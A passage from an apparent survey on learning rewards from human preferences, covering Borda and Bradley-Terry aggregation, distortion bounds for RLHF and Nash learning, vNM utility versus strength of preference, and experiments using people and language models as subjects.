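The win rates assume that readers never err and split evenly when indifferent. Two of the three types prefer medium to short, and two prefer medium to long, so the medium summary has the highest Borda count even though its average utility is the lowest. The Bradley-Terry model scores it 0.69 above the others and matches every frequency exactly, so checking the fit would not reveal the problem. If readers choose with Bradley-Terry noise, the medium summary still comes first, but its lead in average win rate shrinks to 50.3% against 49.8%.

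The proof assumes that the model can give every answer its own reward. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the observed one, since otherwise changing that answer's reward would improve the fit. A higher reward means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by observed win rate. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper on chess tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

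When people choose without error, the Borda count effectively replaces each person's utility for an answer with the answer's percentile in that person's ranking. A desperate need and a mild wish then count equally if they move an answer up by the same number of places. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not think this is always bad, because serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that, under a mild condition on the noise, the Borda ranking agrees with average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. The summaries do not meet this requirement, since readers disagree about short and long ones but not about medium ones.

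The Borda count also depends on which answers the developer includes in the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities for political groups from 1,519 Pew survey questions. For 306 of them, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking even when everyone's preferences stayed the same.

Sometimes no reward scale fits the pooled choices. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) consider three answers where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. The log-odds of each comparison are 0.69, so they add up to 2.08 around the cycle, but differences in reward must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward. The cycle may not show up if the network cannot distinguish some of the answers. Dong and colleagues prove that a more detailed representation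 of the answers loses less information but can expose more comparisons that no reward can fit. The fitted gaps therefore depend partly on which answers the network treats as alike.

### Learning a distribution of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the network predicts a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean and a standard deviation. It uses the same formula for choice probabilities as the reward model with variable noise that Fang and colleagues later proposed. Another version assigns probabilities to evenly spaced utility levels. Developers can take a wide distribution as a sign that people may disagree about an answer.

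They tested the method on a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The network's input did not include which instruction applied. In the version with means and standard deviations, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in utility when the network trained only on the helpfulness data, 77% when it trained only on the harmlessness data, and 53% when it trained on both. The lower figure for the combined data correctly indicated a hidden difference in the annotators' instructions.

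The developer can also score each answer by the bottom of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The version based on utility levels did so for 32% when the researchers scored answers by the mean and 13% when they used the lowest percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66% with both scoring methods, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

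This makes the method useful for finding disagreement and for acting cautiously, but it cannot recover average utility, because Siththaranjan and colleagues' own impossibility theorem covers every algorithm that uses only the comparisons. Their formula also treats the utilities of the two answers as independent, although someone who loves long summaries probably dislikes short ones.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

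In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility can be lost when a method trains on many people's pooled choices. They consider one prompt and give every user a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer. A user chooses *a* over *b* with probability σ(*k* · [*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)]), where σ is the logistic function and *k*, which is the same for everyone, measures how sharply choices respond to utility. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the method's policy, given unlimited data and the population that makes this ratio largest.

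If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (*k*/2) · (1 + *e*^−*k*) / (1 − *e*^−*k*).

D is 1.08 when *k* is 1, 2.53 when *k* is 5, and about 5 when *k* is 10. To see where these values come from, suppose *k* is 5 and 2.5% of users have a utility of 1 for one special answer and 0 for all the others. The rest have a utility of 0 for the special answer and 0.01 for each of the others. The few strong preferences then balance the many weak ones, and every pair of answers splits 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.025 and the others about 0.01, but the data don't identify it. If there are many answers, a developer who guesses will almost certainly choose a different one.

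The bound gets worse as people choose more reliably, since choices without errors reveal only a ranking. Gölz and colleagues compare the main training methods:

| Method | No limit on moving away from π₀ | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF | More than D, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with *k* |

Nash learning ignores how much better the winning option is, yet no method can guarantee a larger share of the best achievable average utility. Its policy wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility, which limits how far its own average can fall below that rival's. When *k* is 5, the guaranteed share is about 40%.

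RLHF's exponential losses arise when most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The reward is then fitted to that answer at the expense of accuracy on the others, but the policy has to choose among those others because it must stay close to the starting model. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can do as badly when the compared answers come from the starting model itself, as they often do in practice.

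### Labels that recover the average

Shirali and colleagues also ask how people's rewards can sensibly be combined when choices fix only differences in reward. Suppose a developer wants to maximise the reward of the worst-off type of user. Adding 10 to every reward of one type leaves that type's choices unchanged but can alter which type counts as worst off. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards, plus a constant, avoids this problem. The ordinary average is one such sum, with equal weight for each person.

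A developer can recover this average if every type labels every pair. Suppose there are three equally common types, two of which choose Y over X 75% of the time, while the third chooses Y only 5% of the time. Pooled choices favour Y, at 52%. But all three types choose Y 2.8% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.05) and X 5.9% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.95), so unanimous labels favour X by 2.1 to 1. These odds are the product of the three types' odds, so their logarithm is the sum of the three reward gaps. Dividing by three gives the average gap, 0.25 in favour of X.

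This calculation discards the 91% of cases in which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any training rule of this direct kind that finds the right policy must discard them. In a test with three simulated types who preferred answers of different lengths, training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. A developer who can identify the types could instead train a separate reward model for each one and average the results, which uses all the labels but requires more resources.

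With only two comparisons from each person, a developer can estimate how much reward gaps vary between people and adjust the logistic formula for that variation, which partly corrects the error from pooling. Halpern and colleagues report that if utility is a weighted sum of known features, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, under mild structural conditions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate the average preference in a model of this kind, on the assumption that people choose faster when they care more.

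### Noise as a common unit

All these averages assume that one unit of utility means the same for everyone. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) shows how the ranking of options can change without this assumption. In one group, 90% of people have a utility of 1 for some option and 10% have −1. In a second group of the same size, 30% have 1 and 70% have −1. The two group averages sum to 0.4, so the option is better than an alternative with a utility of 0 for everyone. If the second group's utilities are really 3 and −3, the sum is −0.4 and the option is worse. Choice data cannot determine which scale is right, so the analyst has to pick one.

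Bradley-Terry measures each person's preferences in units of that person's noise. Suppose a careful annotator would gain 1 from Y rather than X, a hesitant annotator would gain 2 from X rather than Y, and the careful annotator's choices are three times as sensitive to each unit of benefit. Their log-odds are then 3 for Y and 2 for X. The average benefit favours X by 0.5, but the average log-odds favour Y by 0.5. Unanimous labels recover only the average log-odds. The pooled fit also favours Y, because the careful annotator picks Y 95% of the time and the hesitant one picks X 88% of the time. Gölz and colleagues avoid this mismatch by giving everyone the same *k*, and Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) state that assumption explicitly in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*.

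There is a reasonable case for accepting noise as the unit. A developer can measure it from choices alone, and in 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth similarly treated the smallest noticeable gain in pleasure as equal for everyone. Using this unit also gives no weight to annotators who click at random. Sun and colleagues interpret the sharpness of an annotator's choices as ability. If annotators are all trying to judge the same thing, such as whether a proof is correct, the more able ones should count for more.

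The main objection also follows from that interpretation, because someone's ability to judge answers does not measure how much they stand to gain from them. A tired annotator, or one reading in a second language, will choose less consistently and so count for less, even if the answer matters more to them. The weights would also change from one prompt to the next, because how consistently a person chooses depends on how easy the answers are to compare. An annotator who learned how the system works could gain influence by making their choices more consistent.

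*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) calls people's utilities comparable exactly when they can all be expressed in a common unit, but the obvious alternatives to noise as that unit have problems too. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 gives a person who hardly cares about the answers as much influence as one who cares a great deal. Measuring utility in money gives more influence to the rich, who can pay more for the same benefit. Ratings don't solve the problem either, because some annotators stretch a scale from 0 to 100 and others compress it, as *PEBS* (2026) notes. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* favours a rule with explicit weights for groups, which does not depend on assumptions about whose preferences are more intense.

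A developer can make fewer of these comparisons by giving different people different answers. Brodkey and colleagues train one policy that responds to which groups a user belongs to, and a user can belong to several. They guarantee that, given enough data, the distortion is at most about D within every group at once. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the policy is allowed to always give it, the distortion approaches 1. Each member then gets their favourite answer, so it no longer matters whose unit is larger. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. To measure distortion, they averaged the ratings across people, which again assumes that a point on the scale is worth the same to everyone.

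## Whether utility for risk and strength of preference are the same scale

One person can have a vNM utility, a strong utility and a measurable value function. All three rank sure outcomes in the same order, so each is an increasing function of the others. If the relation between two of them is not linear, those two space the outcomes differently, although each correctly represents the judgments behind it.

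The person who judges the answers A, B and C is such a case. With A at 0 and C at 1, B's position depends on the evidence:

| Evidence | Scale | Position of B |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference between B and an even chance of A or C | vNM utility | 0.50 |
| Frequencies of 88% and 73%, logistic link | Strong utility | 0.67 |
| The same frequencies, unknown link | Strong utility | Between 0.5 and 1 |
| The step from A to B is larger than the step from B to C | Measurable value | Between 0.5 and 1 |

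The vNM utility differs from the other two whatever the link function, but the strong utility and the value function could still coincide. To quantify the gap between vNM utility and value, suppose that further comparisons of steps place B's value at exactly ⅔. B then ranks above the developer's lottery on the value scale but below it on the vNM scale.

### Conditions for agreement

Bouyssou and Vansnick give a necessary and sufficient condition for a vNM utility to represent a person's difference comparisons. For any four outcomes, the person must like an even chance of *w* or *z* at least as much as an even chance of *y* or *x* exactly when they judge the step from *x* to *w* to be at least as large as the step from *z* to *y*. Luce and Raiffa objected that the vNM axioms don't imply this link between gambles and steps. Bouyssou and Vansnick make it an explicit assumption, which an experimenter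 can test.

With few outcomes, even this condition doesn't make the two sets of numbers agree. Bouyssou and Vansnick give an example in which three outcomes have vNM utilities of 0, 1 and 3 and values of 0, 1 and 4. Both sets rank the steps between outcomes by size in the same order, but the middle outcome is a third of the way up one scale and a quarter of the way up the other.

The problem disappears if every lottery has a sure outcome that the person likes equally well, as is plausible for sums of money. A simpler condition is then enough: whenever the person is indifferent between *y* and an even chance of *x* or *z*, they judge the step from *x* to *y* equal to the step from *y* to *z*. The two scales then have the same midpoints, and by repeated halving they agree everywhere, except perhaps in their choice of zero and unit.

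Maurice Allais held that a vNM utility, if one exists, must be the value function. Bouyssou and Vansnick reject the theorem he offered as proof, and a simple counterexample shows that it is false. Someone who ranks lotteries by the average squared value of their outcomes satisfies all the vNM axioms, but their vNM utility is the square of the value function rather than the value function itself.

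Bouyssou and Vansnick still think it reasonable to ask that the two scales agree for a person who accepts the vNM axioms and can compare steps. Such a person might explain a gap between the scales by fear of disappointment, regret, misperceived probabilities or a dislike of gambling itself. But the existing theories of these effects all conflict with a strict reading of the axioms, so the person could not appeal to them. The person could instead reply that they want protection against very bad results and therefore give extra weight to value at the bottom of the scale. That preference concerns only the results and is compatible with every axiom. Agreement between the scales is therefore an additional assumption that the axioms do not imply.

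Wakker (1984), in *Cardinal Coordinate Independence for Expected Utility*, derives strength of preference from bets. Two horses are racing, and a person chooses between two bets:

| | First horse wins | Second horse wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $20 | $30 |
| Bet 2 | $10 | $50 |

Suppose a person is choosing between two bets on a two-horse race. If the first horse wins, bet 1 pays $20 and bet 2 pays $10. If the second horse wins, bet 2 pays more. The person prefers bet 2, but switches to bet 1 when both payments for the first horse are cut by $10, to $10 and nothing. The payments for the second horse haven't changed, so the advantage of $10 over nothing must count for more than the advantage of $20 over $10. Wakker proves that a continuous, complete and transitive ranking of bets fits expected utility exactly when no such comparison is reversed under another event that matters to the person.

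Expected utility therefore already includes a consistent ordering of strengths of preference. But these strengths come from choices between bets, and Wakker does not treat any independent strength of preference as observable. The theorem does not show whether the person would give the same ordering if asked to compare the steps directly.

### Relative risk attitude

James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin proposed in 1982 to measure the difference between the scales. If *v* is the value function and *u* the vNM utility, then *u* = *h*(*v*) for some increasing function *h*. The curvature of *h* shows the person's attitude to risk after accounting for differences in value.

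In Fishburn's example, a person judges $40 to be midway in value between $0 and $100. Suppose they are also indifferent between $30 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble pays $50 on average. Diminishing value explains the drop from $50 to $40, and relative risk aversion explains the drop from $40 to $30. If they were instead indifferent between the gamble and a certain $40, they would be relatively risk-neutral, although an economist who looked only at the money would call them risk-averse.

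For smooth functions of money, differentiating *u* = *h*(*v*) twice gives the same decomposition:

−*u*″/*u*′ = −*v*″/*v*′ + *v*′ · (−*h*″/*h*′).

The left side is the standard measure of risk aversion. The first term on the right comes from diminishing value, and the second from relative risk attitude.

A further assumption reduces *h* to a single number. Take a lottery and the sure outcome that the person likes equally well, and raise the value of every prize and of the sure outcome by the same amount. If the person always remains indifferent, Bouyssou and Vansnick show that *h* is either a straight line or an exponential curve. In the three-answer example, *h* must take ⅔ to ½, and the exponential curve that does so is

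*h*(*v*) = (*e*^(1.44*v*) − 1) / (*e*^1.44 − 1).

Its coefficient −*h*″/*h*′ is −1.44, which is negative, so the person is relatively risk-seeking. The curve also predicts that an answer one third of the way from A to C in value has a vNM utility of 0.19, so the person should find it as good as a 19% chance of C with A otherwise. If they are indifferent at 30% instead, their relative risk attitude isn't constant. If the prediction holds, a developer can collect direct comparisons of steps and use one question about a lottery to convert them to the scale for risky choices.

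### When noisy choices include lotteries

Choice frequencies and lotteries yield the same scale if people choose between lotteries with probability

P(L, M) = F(EU(L) − EU(M)),

where EU is expected utility. A sure outcome is a lottery with one prize, so the same *u* then governs both kinds of choice. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fits this formula, with a logistic link, to language models' choices between lotteries.

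Ryan (2017), in *Random Binary Choices that Satisfy Stochastic Betweenness*, cites reports that as many as 30% of respondents choose differently when they face the same two lotteries again. The economist Pavlo Blavatskyy gave axioms for such choices in 2008:

- *Completeness.* P(L, M) + P(M, L) = 1.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity.* The frequencies for any three lotteries meet the condition that a strong utility requires.
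- *Continuity.* The mixtures of L and M that the person picks over N at least half the time form a closed set, and so do those that they pick at most half the time.
- *Common consequence independence.* P(λL + (1 − λ)N, λM + (1 − λ)N) is the same for every N.

The last axiom adapts vNM independence to choice frequencies. A person chooses between an even chance of C or A and an even chance of B or A. If a different answer D replaces A in both gambles, the person must still choose the first gamble equally often.

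In 2015 Ryan showed that Blavatskyy's fifth axiom follows from the other four. Ryan also made the conclusion more exact by showing that the four axioms hold exactly when some expected utility function and some non-decreasing F reproduce the choice frequencies, and one lottery has at least as high an expected utility as another exactly when the person picks it at least half the time. F may have flat stretches away from zero, so two different gaps in utility can produce the same frequency. A strong utility rules this out because it requires an F that always rises.

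Dagsvik (2005), in *Choice under Uncertainty and Bounded Rationality*, shows what can go wrong even with such an F. Suppose that majority choices between lotteries satisfy vNM independence and continuity, and that the frequencies satisfy the conditions of Debreu's theorem. Then

P(L, M) = G(*h*(EU(L)) − *h*(EU(M))),

where G is a link function and *h* can be any increasing function. Majority choices then follow expected utility, while the frequencies follow a bent version of it. The person in the example could fit this formula with *h*(½) = ⅔.

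A stronger independence axiom makes *h* a straight line. It requires that if a person picks L over M at least as often as L′ over M′, this remains true when all four lotteries are mixed with the same N in the same proportion. The person in the example cannot satisfy this axiom along with the others. B lies halfway between A and C on the lottery scale, so a straight *h* implies that the person picks B over A as often as C over B. The actual frequencies are 88% and 73%, and no link function can assign both to the same difference in utility. A developer can run the same test on anyone by finding an outcome that lotteries place midway between two others and comparing the two frequencies.

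The assumption of equal noise is as doubtful for lotteries as for bicycles and ponies. Suppose a person's log-odds of choosing C over A are 3, and they must choose between a 60% chance of C and a 50% chance of C, with A otherwise. The formula with a logistic link implies that they would take the 60% chance only 57% of the time, but anyone who understands the gambles will take it every time. Peter Fishburn acknowledged a similar flaw in one of his own models, which implies that people sometimes choose $1 over a 99.9% chance of $10,000.

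The economist Mark Machina suggested instead that a person may vary their choices on purpose because they prefer a mixture of two lotteries to either one. The choice frequencies would then show which mixture they prefer, and the formula would wrongly treat them as errors.

### Separating utility from noise

If the formula holds, choices between lotteries provide information that choices between sure outcomes don't. We write P = F(*k* · gap), where *k* is the person's sensitivity to differences in expected utility, and set *u*(A) = 0, *u*(B) = *b* and *u*(C) = 1. Suppose a second person, who does satisfy the formula, picks B over A 85% of the time, C over B 75% of the time and C over A 95% of the time. If the link F is unknown, these frequencies show only that *b* is between 0.5 and 1, as they did for the first person.

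The developer can now add lotteries:

1. Run the standard gamble for B, adjusting *p* until the person picks each option half the time. F(0) is ½ whatever the noise, so *b* = *p*.
2. Offer two gambles of this kind, with chances *p* and *q* of getting C. The gap in expected utility is *p* − *q*, which the developer knows, so varying it traces out the link directly.
3. If the link is logistic, read *k* off that curve. For example, a person who picks the better gamble 68% of the time when the gap is 0.25 has log-odds of 0.75, so *k* is 3.

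Without an assumed link, *k* has no meaning apart from the width of F, but the second step still reveals their combined effect.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) proves a general version for a logistic link. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the choice probabilities determine both *k* and the utilities, provided the lotteries differ in enough directions and the choices connect them all.

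In practice the gain can be tiny. Helzner simulated agents with three outcomes and compared two sets of 50 choices. In one set, the agent had to form its own beliefs about the chances in every choice. The other set replaced 25 of these with choices between lotteries with stated chances. Over 100 simulations, the replacement narrowed the interval for the utilities by 0.8% and did not detectably reduce the error of the estimates. By contrast, increasing the number of choices of the first kind from 25 to 50 cut the error in *k* by 27%.

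The simulated agents were very noisy, which probably explains much of the result. In half of them *k* is below 1, so they choose the best outcome over the worst less than 73% of the time. Even when every question compares B with a gamble close to it in utility, the standard error of *b* after *n* answers is about 2/(*k*√*n*). For *k* = 1 and 25 answers that is 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. For *k* = 3, a developer would need nearly 180 answers to reduce it to 0.05. Helzner also did not choose the lotteries to be as informative as possible or compare them with choices between sure outcomes. The simulation therefore shows that identification can be useless at a realistic sample size, but it doesn't measure the advantage of lotteries in general.

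### Experiments with people

Suppes was right to doubt that people take stated probabilities at face value. Prospect theory, a descriptive account of choice by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, replaces each probability with a decision weight. One common formula is

*w*(*p*) = exp(−(−ln *p*)^γ),

which Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, use for simulated people. With γ = 0.61, a typical value for gains, it gives these weights to the chance of the better prize:

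| Stated chance | 1% | 5% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision weight | 8% | 14% | 35% | 45% | 56% | 85% |

Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee ran the first laboratory measurement of vNM utility in 1951, with Harvard students and members of the National Guard. Participants could accept or refuse bets on poker dice, in which they won a stated sum if they beat a given hand and lost five cents otherwise. Mosteller and Nogee repeated the offers and varied the sum. Participants accepted gradually more often as the sum grew, and the sum a participant accepted half the time was taken as the point of indifference.

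Mosteller and Nogee's experiment used choice frequencies to locate a point on a lottery scale. If a participant is indifferent to a bet with a chance *p* of winning, the utility gained by winning is (1 − *p*)/*p* times the utility lost by losing. For a 5% chance, the ratio is 19. But if the participant gives that chance a weight of 14% and the loss the remaining 86%, the true ratio is only about 6. Mosteller and Nogee would have counted the difference as part of the utility of money. They also had no separate measure of strength of preference, so the experiment could show that people have roughly orderly utilities for risk, but not whether those utilities also measure strength of preference.

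In their 1957 experiment, Davidson, Suppes and Siegel used a die marked with nonsense syllables to avoid stating probabilities. They offered bets with gains and losses of a few cents, and derived utility differences from the choices where they could. According to Baccelli and Mongin, the data did not settle whether people maximise expected utility, as Suppes later recognised. Luce reached the same conclusion in 1979.

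Decision weights also undermine Ramsey's test for an event with probability ½, on which the experiment relied. Suppose a participant gives the better prize a weight of 0.45, whichever syllable brings it. Swapping the prizes between the syllables makes no difference to them, so the die passes the test even though neither result has a weight of ½ in the way the theory requires. If *w* is the best and *z* the worst of four prizes, and *y* is better than *x*, preferring the bet on *w* or *z* to the bet on *y* or *x* then shows only that

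0.45 · [*u*(*w*) − *u*(*y*)] > 0.55 · [*u*(*x*) − *u*(*z*)],

and the first difference need not be compared on equal terms with the second.

Neither experiment compared utility for risk with direct judgments of value. Several later ones did, and Bouyssou and Vansnick report that most found large differences between the two scales for the same person. Participants in two of the studies attributed the differences to features of risk itself. Roman Krzysztofowicz's 1983 study, which reused some of the earlier data, was the only one Bouyssou and Vansnick knew of that could test whether relative risk attitude is constant. In many cases, an exponential curve could link the two scales, as a constant attitude requires.

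The evidence that utility for risk and strength of preference are different scales is weaker than it looks. Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville found in 1983 that a person's vNM utility and value function differed by about as much as two vNM utilities measured in different ways. If expected utility held, the method of measurement would not matter. Since changing the method can produce a difference about that large, a developer can't attribute the difference between vNM utility and the value function to relative risk attitude. Bouyssou and Vansnick add that, when they wrote, nobody had checked whether the value function also depends on how the experimenter asks.

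Probability weighting could explain these discrepancies. If someone is indifferent between a sum of money and a ⅔ chance of the top prize, the standard gamble gives the sum a utility of 0.67, but the decision weight is 0.56. At a ⅓ chance, the utility is 0.33 and the weight is 0.35, so the correction is small. The two measurements therefore give inconsistent utilities under expected utility, but can fit a single curve when weights replace probabilities.

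Mohammed Abdellaoui, Carolina Barrios and Peter Wakker tested this explanation in 2007. They measured the utility of money from risky choices in several ways, and separately asked the participants to compare strengths of preference for changes in money. One of their methods cancels the decision weights. Keep two sums *r* and *R* fixed, with *R* larger, and find ever larger sums *x*₀, *x*₁ and *x*₂, all above *R*, such that the person is indifferent

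- between *x*₁ if E happens and *r* otherwise, and *x*₀ if E happens and *R* otherwise;
- between *x*₂ if E happens and *r* otherwise, and *x*₁ if E happens and *R* otherwise.

If π is the weight of E, both π[*u*(*x*₁) − *u*(*x*₀)] and π[*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] equal (1 − π)[*u*(*R*) − *u*(*r*)]. The steps from *x*₀ to *x*₁ and from *x*₁ to *x*₂ are therefore equal in utility, whatever π is. Wakker's horse race uses the same method, comparing advantages under one event while the other event stays fixed.

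The different methods gave conflicting utilities under expected utility, as in earlier work, but under prospect theory they gave a consistent scale that agreed well with the direct judgments. This is the best evidence that utility for risk and strength of preference can coincide, but it applies to prospect theory's utility, not the one that the standard gamble measures. The agreement was also for money and across a group, so it doesn't establish that the scales coincide for the quality of a medical answer or for every participant.

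For the person in the three-answer example, the usual correction for decision weights widens the gap. If an even chance has a weight of 45%, B's utility falls from 0.50 to 0.45, further from its value of 0.67. The two would match only if the person gave the even chance of C a weight of 67%, but people typically underweight even chances. When the gamble offers a 48% chance of C, the person prefers B, but averaging the corrected utilities with the true probabilities favours the gamble, at 0.48 against 0.45. A developer who uses that average to decide what to serve treats the person's decision weights as a mistake.

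### Language models as subjects

Language models can answer thousands of such questions, which makes some of these tests much easier to run. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and fitted Thurstone's model, with a separate mean and variance for each outcome. They then did the same for lotteries over outcomes and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average fitted utility of its prizes.

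This tests whether Dagsvik's *h* is a straight line. If choice frequencies and risky choices reflect the same utility scale, an even chance of two outcomes should have a fitted utility midway between theirs. The person in the example likes an even chance of A or C as much as B, so its fitted utility would be about 0.67, rather than the 0.5 midway between the utilities of A and C.

Mazeika and colleagues found that this gap is smaller on average in more capable models. The same holds when a model has to work out the probabilities itself, as with "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", whose utility should be an average over the possible candidates. For outcomes of this kind, the correlation between a model's score on a general-knowledge test and the size of the gap was −0.68.

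A smaller gap is evidence that a single scale fits both kinds of choice better, but the average absolute error does not separate a systematic bend in the scale from random misfit. The researchers also did not ask the models to compare differences between outcomes, so the result is not evidence about measurable value. A model might also calculate the average of a stated lottery because it learned from its training texts that this is the recommended method.

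More recent models come close to choosing by average money. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models take a gamble in preference to a sure option:

| Model | Gamble has the higher average | Same average | Gamble has the lower average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 57% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 32% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 28% | 3% |
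| GPT-5 nano | 100% | 14% | 0% |

The last three usually prefer the sure option when the averages are equal, as a mildly risk-averse person would. But GPT-5 nano chose the gamble at equal averages 44% of the time in another condition of the experiment and never in a second study with a narrower set of gambles. It may be following a tie-breaking rule that depends on the presentation. A model that follows expected value closely is also a poor subject for the frequency method, because its near-certain choices leave little variation from which to infer the size of a difference.

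*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) estimated vNM utilities from models' decisions about contracts that they might fail to fulfil. The decisions approximately maximised expected utility, given each model's own estimate of its chance of success. Most models' risk aversion was roughly constant but fell after substantial losses, as prospect theory would suggest. These utility estimates depend on the chances the models reported, so if a model acts on a lower chance than it reports, its caution will look like risk aversion.

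A fitted utility can also predict a model's choices without measuring how strongly anything motivates it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven models, and the utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Blind judges preferred work done for a high-utility outcome over work done for a low-utility one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a direct appeal to make an effort won 77% of its comparisons, so the judges could detect better work.

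### Learning rewards from people who weight probabilities

If people weight probabilities, a reward model that assumes expected utility will attribute the weighting to the outcomes. Tung and colleagues study this error in robots that move among pedestrians, where each action has a range of possible results, including a small chance of a collision. With their formula and a typical setting for losses (γ = 0.69), a person gives a 1% risk of collision a weight of nearly 6%. A learner that uses the actual 1% would need a collision penalty about six times as large to explain the same choices. The inflated penalty would then distort decisions wherever collisions are more likely, because people exaggerate larger risks less.

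Tung and colleagues build both accounts into the Bradley-Terry formula. One learner computes the expected reward of each action, and the other fits the reward together with the parameters of prospect theory. Simulated users compared actions, each with 50 simulated results. When the users followed prospect theory, the second learner chose better actions and improved with more data, while the first learner's regret, the value lost by choosing the wrong action, stayed higher. When the users followed expected utility, the first learner did better because it had fewer parameters to estimate.

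All the users were simulated, and those who weighted probabilities followed the same family of formulas as the learner that did well. The experiment therefore shows that a learner does worse when it assumes the wrong account of risk, but not which account fits the people who would train a robot. Tung and colleagues also measured regret by the simulated user's own valuation, including decision weights. A developer who thinks a sixfold weight on rare collisions is a misperception would want the robot to use the learned reward with the true probabilities, and would need a different measure of success.

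## Whether people can report strength of preference well enough to train on

Annotators reject an answer with a spelling slip about as often as one with a dangerous drug dose, but they can say that the first is slightly worse than the alternative and the second much worse. A developer who asks them how much worse an answer is doesn't have to infer strength of preference from errors or gambles. Whitfill and Slocum note that earlier alignment researchers avoided numerical feedback because they feared it would be noisy, hard to compare between annotators and tiring to give.

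### Scores against comparisons

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the first of these fears with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They gave each task to 100 people and assigned each person at random to one of two versions. One version asked for numbers, such as the distance between two cities. The other showed the same items in pairs and asked which number was larger. To put both on the same footing, Shah and colleagues converted the numbers into comparisons. Five of the tasks had correct answers:

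| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

The results suggest that people don't compare two items by scoring each one in their heads. If they did, their scores would contain at least as much information as their comparisons.

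A comparison gives only one bit of information, so fewer errors per label do not guarantee better estimates. Shah and colleagues prove that under Thurstone's model, with noise of known size, the estimation error shrinks at the same rate for comparisons and numerical ratings as labels accumulate. Comparisons are therefore better when their noise is low enough. But the guarantee for comparisons weakens as the items differ more in value, because choices between them become nearly certain.

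Suppose annotators report the gap between two answers directly, in Bradley-Terry's log-odds units, with a typical error of 3. The average of *n* reports then has a standard error of 3/√*n*, whatever the size of the gap. An estimate from *n* choices has a standard error of about 2/√*n* when the answers are evenly matched, but 10/√*n* when people pick the better one 99% of the time. Reports become more informative than choices once people pick the better answer more than about 87% of the time. Reports could therefore help most with large differences, where the choice of link function also matters most.

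Shah and colleagues' participants scored one item at a time. With a strength label, the annotator instead picks the better of two items and grades how strong the preference is, so the developer can keep the choice and ignore the grade if it proves too noisy. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both individual ratings and graded comparisons for the same answers. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so comparisons captured distinctions that the five-point ratings missed. Yet coarse scores can evidently be good enough for training, since a reward model trained on the ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, a test of whether a model ranks the better of two answers higher, against 91.5% for one trained on the choices with Bradley-Terry.

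### How strength enters training

In an early method from robotics, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let people move a slider to show how much they preferred one of two robot movements. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) treats the slider's position as a number between −1 and 1. In simulations and two user studies, Wilde and colleagues found that robots learned more effectively from the slider than from plain choices.

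Language-model developers have mostly used verbal grades. For its Llama 2 models, Meta added a margin to the Bradley-Terry loss. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, compare this with later methods. Let Δ be the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the rejected one. Training then minimises one of these quantities, averaged over the pairs:

| Method | Loss for one pair | Role of the strength label |
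|---|---|---|
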